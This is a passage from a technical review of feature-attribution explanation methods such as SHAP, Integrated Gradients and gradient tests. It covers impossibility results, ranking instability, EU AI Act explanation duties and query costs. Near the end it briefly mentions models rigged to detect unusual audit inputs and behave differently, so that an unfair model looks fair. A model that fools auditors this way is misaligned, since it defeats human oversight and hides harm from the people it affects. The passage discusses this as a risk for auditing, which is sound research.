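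The best straight-line approximation to $f(x) = x^2$ between −1 and 1 is the constant 1/2, which is off by 1/2 at the ends and in the middle. Every other line is off by more than that somewhere in the interval. The gradient at 0.5 gives the line $x - 0.25$, which is very accurate near 0.5, but at $x = -1$ it gives −1.25, while the model outputs 1.

The theorem amounts to the observation that a line can't follow a curve everywhere. The neighbourhood where the explanation fits badly can be far from the input, so the theorem doesn't show that an explanation fails where the user needs it. In practice, nobody can say which method is best without first specifying the neighbourhood. If $f$ itself belongs to the simple class, $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero and the theorem imposes no constraint. Han and colleagues use this case to set a minimum standard, which is that a method given a linear model to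 explain should recover it exactly.

An explanation can fit a model well without being informative. The line $x - 0.25$ fits $x^2$ well near 0.5, but it fits equally well there for countless models that have nothing else in common with $x^2$.

### Ranking correlated features when good models disagree

So far the model has stayed the same while the user tries to learn about it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask whether an explanation would survive retraining. They consider rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, such as the average size of their SHAP scores, and want three properties:

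- A ranking is *faithful* if it reflects the importances in the model it describes.
- It is *stable* if retraining the model doesn't change it.
- It is *complete* if it ranks every pair of features, with no ties. This has nothing to do with scores that add up to the output, which is what completeness means elsewhere in this literature.

No ranking method has all three properties if the training data admit two equally good models that order some pair of features differently. Caraker and colleagues call this condition the Rashomon property. In machine learning, the related term "Rashomon effect" means the existence of many different but equally good models.

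Suppose a lender records income twice, once from payslips ($x_1$) and once from tax returns ($x_2$), and the two always agree. The models $1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and $0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$ then make identical predictions for every applicant. A faithful ranking puts $x_1$ first for one model and $x_2$ first for the other. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models, and a complete ranking can't contain ties, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. This is the whole proof, which Caraker and colleagues describe as simple.

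The paper also estimates how unequal the importances become. Gradient boosting builds a model from many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. Whichever of two correlated features enters first absorbs most of the signal they share. The paper's formula for the ratio of their importances is $1/(1 - \rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, so a correlation of 0.8 gives a ratio of about 2.8. A smaller ratio fitted the paper's experiments better. For the lasso, a form of linear regression that tends to keep one of two similar features and drop the other, the ratio is infinite. In random forests, which build their trees independently, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

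The authors checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. The project contains 305 theorems and lemmas, of which 80 have proofs of at least five lines and the rest are mostly definitions or one-step consequences. Lean confirms that the core theorem follows from the Rashomon property without any other assumption. The remaining results draw on 16 axioms. One is that a feature's importance is exactly proportional to how often the model uses it, such as how many times a tree splits on it. Lean can't check whether real training behaves this way, but using it exposed two logical inconsistencies in an earlier set of axioms.

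As of May 2026, the work was a preprint by three independent researchers, with no journal or conference named on its title page. It wrongly describes Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist. IG and SHAP have both properties, and a reviewer would probably have caught the error.

The paper's abstract also overstates how often the problem occurs when it says that ranking correlated features "reduces to a coin flip". The odds are even only if training treats the two features alike. The paper's own example uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are correlated but not interchangeable, so one may rank higher nearly every time. How often rankings flip has to be measured. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed some instability.

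Whether instability is a fault depends on what the ranking is for. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the model that rejected her, not about another model the lender might have trained. But instability is a problem for a researcher who treats the top feature as a finding about a disease or a market, because another random seed could have produced a different finding. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* similarly argues that even a faithful explanation can be arbitrary when many models fit equally well.

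Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP importances over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when two features can't be separated. This gives up completeness, which seems the right property to give up. A tie is the correct answer for the two income records. But the average describes a family of models, so it can't replace an explanation of the model in use.

### Whether these explanations satisfy Article 86

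Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI systems. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization using the system must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

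Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanation methods could be appropriate under this law. They consider the output meaningless unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs, and they doubt that legislators had this in mind. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) made an earlier, partly legal case that focused on situations where the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. Günther and colleagues' argument also applies to providers with the best intentions.

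The mathematics supports part of this conclusion. If the same scores fit both a model in which more income helps and one in which it hurts, an applicant can hardly learn from them how income affected her chances. But Article 86 concerns a single decision and doesn't require an explanation to narrow down a class of functions. A lender could meet some of the duty without any attribution, for example by stating which records the system used and whether a person reviewed its output.

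Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that an explanation only needs to concern one decision. They reply that the common methods all probe the model at other inputs, so an explanation necessarily implies something about those inputs, and that nobody can judge a method from isolated explanations. This is a good reason to test methods their way, but it doesn't show that the law uses the same test. Their conclusion also depends on the model, because a lender with a linear model can give an informative explanation with existing methods.

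*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* takes a more hopeful view, though it is hardly an independent rebuttal. It argues that counterfactuals and SHAP scores could help meet Article 86 if they come with a card explaining what the recipient may conclude from them. The provider would supply the card under Article 13, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output. Those organizations could then base their explanations to affected people on the card. The Article 13 duties apply from December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring. The European standards bodies are still writing the technical standards that providers will use to show compliance.

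Article 13 requires providers to report known circumstances that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and Caraker and colleagues read this as a duty to disclose unstable rankings. That reading is plausible when someone relies on the ranking, for instance to check whether a model discriminates through a feature correlated with race, but an unstable ranking that nobody relies on creates no such risk.

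## When counterfactual questions can be answered, and at what cost

The guessing theorem assumes a rich model class, a baseline far from the input, and a user who sees only the scores. Someone who can relax one of these assumptions can often find out how the model responds to a change, though sometimes only by running it a great many times.

### Linear and additive models

If the user knows that the model is linear, one list of scores is enough to answer counterfactual questions. For $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ at the input $(4, 5)$ with baseline $(1, 7)$, IG and SHAP both give the scores $(9, 4)$. The first feature is 3 above its baseline and the second is 2 below, so dividing the scores by 3 and −2 gives the coefficients, which are also 3 and −2. The user can then predict the effect of any change. For example, raising both features by 1 raises the output by 1.

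To recover a linear model's coefficients by dividing each attribution by the feature's distance from its baseline value, a user needs to know the baseline. The division fails for a feature that equals its baseline value. If the baseline is a dataset, the user measures the distance from the feature's average. Günther and colleagues cite a proof that LIME also recovers the coefficients of a linear model.

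In an additive model, which is a sum of one-feature functions, each score is the total change in output between the baseline and the input due to that feature. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = |x_1 - 3| + 2x_2,$$

with input $(5, 4)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$. The first feature contributes 2 at the input and 3 at the baseline, so its score is −1. This correctly answers one counterfactual question: setting $x_1$ back to 0 would raise the output by 1, whatever the value of $x_2$. But the local slope in $x_1$ is $+1$. Dividing the score by the distance gives −0.2, which is not the slope anywhere.

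A second explanation supplies the missing information, as in Enouen and Liu's SHAP trace. The score is $-1$ at $x_1 = 5$ and $0$ at $x_1 = 6$, so moving from 5 to 6 raises the output by $0 - (-1) = 1$. For an additive model, a plot of one feature's scores against its values has exactly the shape of that feature's effect.

### What the gradient can detect

The gradient can still answer questions about small changes for models that are neither linear nor additive. Bilodeau and colleagues claim that it does so perfectly where IG and SHAP can do no better than guessing. They test the null hypothesis that no change of at most $\delta$ in feature $j$ moves the output by more than $\delta\varepsilon/2$ against the alternative that some such change moves it by more than $\delta\varepsilon$. According to Proposition 3.5, for every $\varepsilon$ there is a $\delta$ for which a gradient-based test has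 a specificity and sensitivity of 1.

The proof relies on the definition of a derivative, which guarantees that a differentiable function is close to a straight line over a short enough distance. How short depends on the function, so the proof's $\delta$ depends on the model. But the proposition requires a single $\delta$ that works for every model in the class.

For the class of all differentiable functions, no such $\delta$ exists. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, compare the constant model $f_0 = 0$ with

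$$f_1(t) = 10\,(t - x_j)^2.$$

The second model is flat at $x_j$, but its output changes by 0.1 at a distance of 0.1, which is more than the 0.05 that the alternative requires. Both models have a gradient of zero at the input, so every test treats them alike, and its specificity and sensitivity can't add up to more than 1. For any other $\delta$, the function $2\varepsilon(t - x_j)^2/\delta$ can serve as the second model.

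A smoothness bound shared by all the models repairs the claim. Suppose the slope in feature $j$ changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of that feature. As before, a straight line with the slope $s$ at the input then predicts the output at a distance $\delta$ to within $\beta\delta^2/2$. A null model must therefore satisfy $|s| \le \varepsilon/2 + \beta\delta/2$. An alternative model must satisfy $|s| > \varepsilon - \beta\delta/2$. These ranges don't overlap if

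$$\delta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2\beta},$$

and the test "reject if $|s| > 3\varepsilon/4$" then makes no mistakes. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, it works for changes of up to 0.25.

Proposition 3.6, the other half of the comparison, applies the guessing bound to IG and SHAP. Its proof compares a flat line with a line of slope 1, which works for one fixed $\delta$. IG and SHAP can also fail under the smoothness bound that lets the gradient succeed. The model $f(t) = t - t^2/2$ has a slope of 1 at $t = 0$, and its slope falls by 1 per unit of $t$. With a baseline of 2, both methods assign it a score of $f(0) - f(2) = 0$ at $t = 0$, the same as for a constant model.

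A single backward pass through a network gives the slopes for all features, so the gradient test takes little computation. However, it requires $\beta$, which is hard to know. This is the same kind of curvature limit that makes gradients informative in Günther and colleagues' framework. A ReLU network has no such limit, because its slopes jump wherever a neuron switches on or off. This may partly explain why gradients beat guessing on only some of the datasets in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments.

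### Running the model on changed inputs

The direct way to learn how a model responds to a change is to make the change and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues found the true answers this way in their experiments, with 20 runs per feature. If the user asks about one particular change, such as an income of 60,000 instead of 50,000, one extra run gives the exact answer.

The user needs more runs to rule out an effect anywhere in a range. Theorem 5.1 covers this case for spurious features. Under the corrected definition from the earlier discussion of recourse and spurious features, the null hypothesis is that the output stays the same as feature $j$ rises by up to $\delta$. The alternative is that it changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in that range. She samples $n$ changed values at random, runs the model on each, and rejects the null hypothesis if any output changes.

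Bilodeau and colleagues' main text gives the rejection threshold as $\varepsilon$, whereas the formal test in their Appendix D rejects if any output exceeds 0. The threshold of 0 is the right one. A model's effect may reach $\varepsilon$ at only one point, and a random sample would almost certainly miss that point. (In practice, rounding can change an output slightly, so the user needs a small tolerance, which makes detection a little less likely.)

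The theorem also assumes that the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature. An effect of size $\varepsilon$ can't vanish abruptly, so it remains visible for a distance of $\varepsilon/L$ on either side of its peak. A random query lands in that interval with probability $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$, and the chance that at least one of $n$ queries does so is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

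With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each query succeeds with probability 0.4, so five queries detect the effect 92% of the time. The specificity is 1 because the model's output never changes when there is no effect.

The formula slightly overstates sensitivity. If the effect peaks at the end of the range, only half of the interval lies within the range. Each query then succeeds with probability 0.2, and five queries detect the effect only 67% of the time. Since sensitivity is a worst-case measure, the correct formula has $\varepsilon/(L\delta)$ in place of $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$.

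Evenly spaced queries avoid this problem. With three queries, at one sixth, one half and five sixths of the range, every point is within 0.0084 of a query. A query can detect an effect of 0.01 from up to 0.01 away, so these three always detect it.

### The cost of changing many features together

A watermark covers many pixels, and the model may respond only when several of them change. If the user lets $p$ features vary together, a random query has to land close enough to the peak in every feature, so its chance of success is the one-feature chance raised to the power $p$. For ten features, the printed formula gives $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 9,500.

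Bilodeau and colleagues say that roughly 20,000 queries give a sensitivity of over 90% in this case, but their formula gives 88% for 20,000 and requires about 22,000 for 90%. The correction for peaks at the edge matters far more, because the success rate can fall by half in every feature. The table shows how many queries each approach needs at the same settings. Here $L$ limits the change in output relative to the largest change in any one feature.

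| Features changed together | Random, 90% detection, printed formula | Random, 90% detection, peak in a corner | Grid, certain detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| 2 | 14 | 57 | 9 |
| 5 | 224 | 7,195 | 243 |
| 10 | about 22,000 | about 22.5 million | 59,049 |

So 20,000 random queries would find an effect in the corner of a ten-feature range only about 0.2% of the time.

No method of choosing the queries avoids exponential growth for a rich model class. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that even if each query also returns the gradient,

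$$\text{Spec} + \text{Sens} \le 1 + \frac{n}{\lfloor L\delta/(2\varepsilon) \rfloor^p},$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. To prove this, they divide the range into small cubes and hide an effect in the cube that the queries are least likely to visit. With ten features at the settings above, a test with no false alarms needs at least 922 queries to reach 90% sensitivity.

The number of combinations also depends heavily on $L$. If the user knows only that $L$ is at most 10, the grid needs 26 values per feature, or about 140 trillion combinations for ten features.

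Testing ten features one at a time with the three-point grid takes 30 queries, whereas estimating SHAP in Bilodeau and colleagues' tabular experiments took up to 50,000 model runs per example. One-at-a-time tests can miss joint effects, though. For example, the output of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(0, 0)$ stays at zero if either feature rises alone but increases if both rise. Often the user doesn't need to search all the combinations. A hospital can find out what happens when the whole watermark disappears by replacing it with plain background and running the model once.

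Bilodeau and colleagues list several more efficient methods that search for influential changes, for instance by learning which parts of a picture to blur. They note that nobody has established which tasks these methods are guaranteed to work for.

### Making the changed input the baseline

The user can also keep the attribution method but choose a baseline that fits her question. The guessing theorem requires a baseline outside the range she cares about, so it does not apply if the baseline is the changed input. Completeness then guarantees that the scores add up to the change in output she asked about.

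If the input and baseline differ in only one feature, IG and SHAP give that feature a score equal to the change in output. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at $(2, 3)$ with baseline $(1, 3)$, both give $(3, 0)$, and lowering $x_1$ from 2 to 1 lowers the output by 3, which two model runs would also show.

The attribution adds information only when several features change, because it then divides the total change in output among them. The scores are guaranteed only to add up to that total, so a feature's score can differ from the effect of changing that feature alone. With baseline $(1, 1)$, the scores are $(2, 3)$, which add up to the correct total of 5, but changing the first feature alone lowers the output by 3, and changing the second alone lowers it by 4.

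Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, use this approach for medical images. They argue that the baseline for a diseased patient should be a realistic healthy image similar to the patient's own. A baseline of zeros is particularly bad for recordings of pressure in the oesophagus. Missing pressure can be the sign of disease, and IG then gives the diseased areas low scores.

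The first guarantee assumes a perfect counterfactual $b^*$, an image that differs from the patient's only in the diseased pixels. With $b^*$ as the baseline, IG gives all the other pixels a score of zero because they match the baseline. The result is certain but not very informative, since anyone who had $b^*$ could find the diseased pixels by subtraction.

The second guarantee covers an imperfect baseline $b$:

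$$\lVert \text{IG}(x; b) - \text{IG}(x; b^*) \rVert \le \left(\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert x - b^* \rVert + G\right)\lVert b - b^* \rVert.$$

Here $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient changes, which again excludes ReLU networks, and $G$ limits the slopes. A baseline closer to the perfect one has a smaller maximum error, although its actual error may still be larger than that of a more distant baseline.

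Geiger and colleagues generated healthy versions of images with two kinds of model, a variational autoencoder (VAE) and a diffusion model. They then measured how much of the total attribution fell outside the region annotated as diseased, where lower is better:

| Baseline or method | Oesophageal pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blurred image | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
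| 50 training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Healthy version, diffusion | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Healthy version, VAE | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Subtracting the VAE version, without IG | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The healthy baselines did best overall, and IG improved on simple subtraction, but at least 60% of the attribution fell outside the annotated region. Some of that attribution may be correct, because a classifier can use information that the annotators did not mark. The test measures agreement with medical annotations, so it can't show whether the scores predict the model's response to a change. Geiger and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the extra computation needed to generate a new image for every patient.

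### Testing the scores against the model

A third option is to publish the results of direct tests alongside the scores. The SHAP card in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* includes a band that runs from the smallest to the largest change in the prediction when the software varies a feature, such as age, for the patient and the 50 most similar patients. The band makes no assumptions about the model, but it strictly covers only the patients and ages tested. Trying 20 ages for each of 50 patients would take 1,000 model runs per feature, in addition to the SHAP calculation. A doctor concerned with one patient could get a more direct answer by varying that patient's age 20 times. The band helps show whether the answer also holds for similar people.

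### Dropping features with small SHAP scores

Scientists often average the absolute SHAP scores of each feature over a dataset and drop the features with the lowest averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can go wrong even if a feature's score is exactly zero in every case. Their example uses data that lie on a ring, but four cases are enough. Suppose a model of two features has these outputs:

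| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ | $x_2 = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | 1 (data) | −5 | −1 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 0 (data) | 0 (data) | 0 |
| $x_1 = 2$ | −2 | 4 | 0 (data) |

Only the four combinations marked "data" occur, and they are equally common. With these four as the background, the SHAP score of $x_1$ is zero for all of them, even though changing only $x_1$, from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, changes the output from 1 to 0. The score of $x_2$ changes from 0.75 to −0.25, although $x_2$ stays the same. These scores are possible because of the outputs for combinations that never occur.

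Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if the score is zero for every combination of values that the features take separately, the model does not depend on the feature there. With two features the proof is short. Write $\bar f_1(x_1)$ for the average output when only $x_1$ is fixed, $\bar f_2(x_2)$ for the average when only $x_2$ is fixed, and $\bar f$ for the overall average. The score of $x_1$ is zero when

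$$f(x_1, x_2) + \bar f_1(x_1) = \bar f + \bar f_2(x_2).$$

If this holds for all combinations, averaging both sides over $x_2$ turns the left side into $2\bar f_1(x_1)$ and the right side into a constant, so $\bar f_1$ is constant. The original equation then implies that $f$ depends only on $x_2$.

Applying this result means shuffling each column of the data separately and computing SHAP on the shuffled data, which takes one extra line of code and no change to the SHAP software. In the example, shuffling can produce the case $(0, 1)$, where the score of $x_1$ is −2.75 with the full shuffled distribution as background.

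If outputs lie between 0 and 1 and a feature's average absolute score on the shuffled distribution is at most $\varepsilon$, some function that ignores the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below $d^2\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of features. This condition is demanding, since with 20 features, guaranteeing a root-mean-square error of 0.05 requires an average score of about 0.000006. A similar bound, with an added term for sampling error, holds for KernelSHAP no matter how badly it approximates the true SHAP values.

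The guarantee limits the error on shuffled data, but the error on real data can be much larger. Suppose a fraud model outputs 1 if an order's billing and delivery postcodes match and 0 if they don't. There are 1,000 equally common postcodes, and the two match in half of all real orders. On the original data, the average absolute SHAP score of the billing postcode is 0.25. After shuffling, the postcodes match in only one order in 1,000, and the average falls to 0.001. The theorem then guarantees that the model's output can be predicted without the billing postcode with an error below 0.004. On real orders, however, the best prediction without it is always 0.5, which has a mean squared error of 0.25.

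A feature that scores exactly zero on all shuffled combinations is safe to drop, because those combinations include the real cases. When features are strongly related, one with a small score may not be safe to drop. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend SHAP as the first choice for dropping features, and say that better methods exist. In the postcode example, comparing predictions on real orders with and without the billing postcode would expose the problem.

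### When the changed input is unrealistic

Most of these methods run the model on inputs that may never occur. This matters if the user wants to act on the answer or takes the model's response to a strange input as evidence about ordinary ones, but not if she only wants to know how the function behaves.

Geiger and colleagues found signs of this problem in tests that replace the highest-scoring pixels and measure the drop in the classifier's confidence. They made a reference map by removing all scores outside the diseased region. This map should have done well, but did not on any of the three datasets. Either the classifier was using information elsewhere in the image or it was reacting to the unnatural replacement pixels, and the test could not distinguish the two.

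Unrealistic inputs also let a dishonest provider cheat. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work that exploited SHAP's use of such inputs to make an unfair model look fair. An auditor who queries a model directly faces the same risk if the model can detect unusual inputs and respond to them differently.

Keeping the changed inputs realistic requires knowing how features change together. The explanation-card paper describes a 32-year-old applicant who must raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. If she saves $5,000 a year, she will be 34 when she reapplies, so running the model with the higher balance and her current age tests a combination of features she will never have.

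The loan card described earlier addresses this by stating which other changes leave the advice valid. For a decision tree, the software can read these changes from the splits. For other models, the slope limit $L$ gives a safe range after a single query. If the recommended input scores 0.02 above the acceptance threshold and $L = 1$, all the features can change by up to 0.02 on their scales without altering the decision. If two years of ageing falls within that range, the applicant can rely on the advice for as long as the lender keeps the same model.
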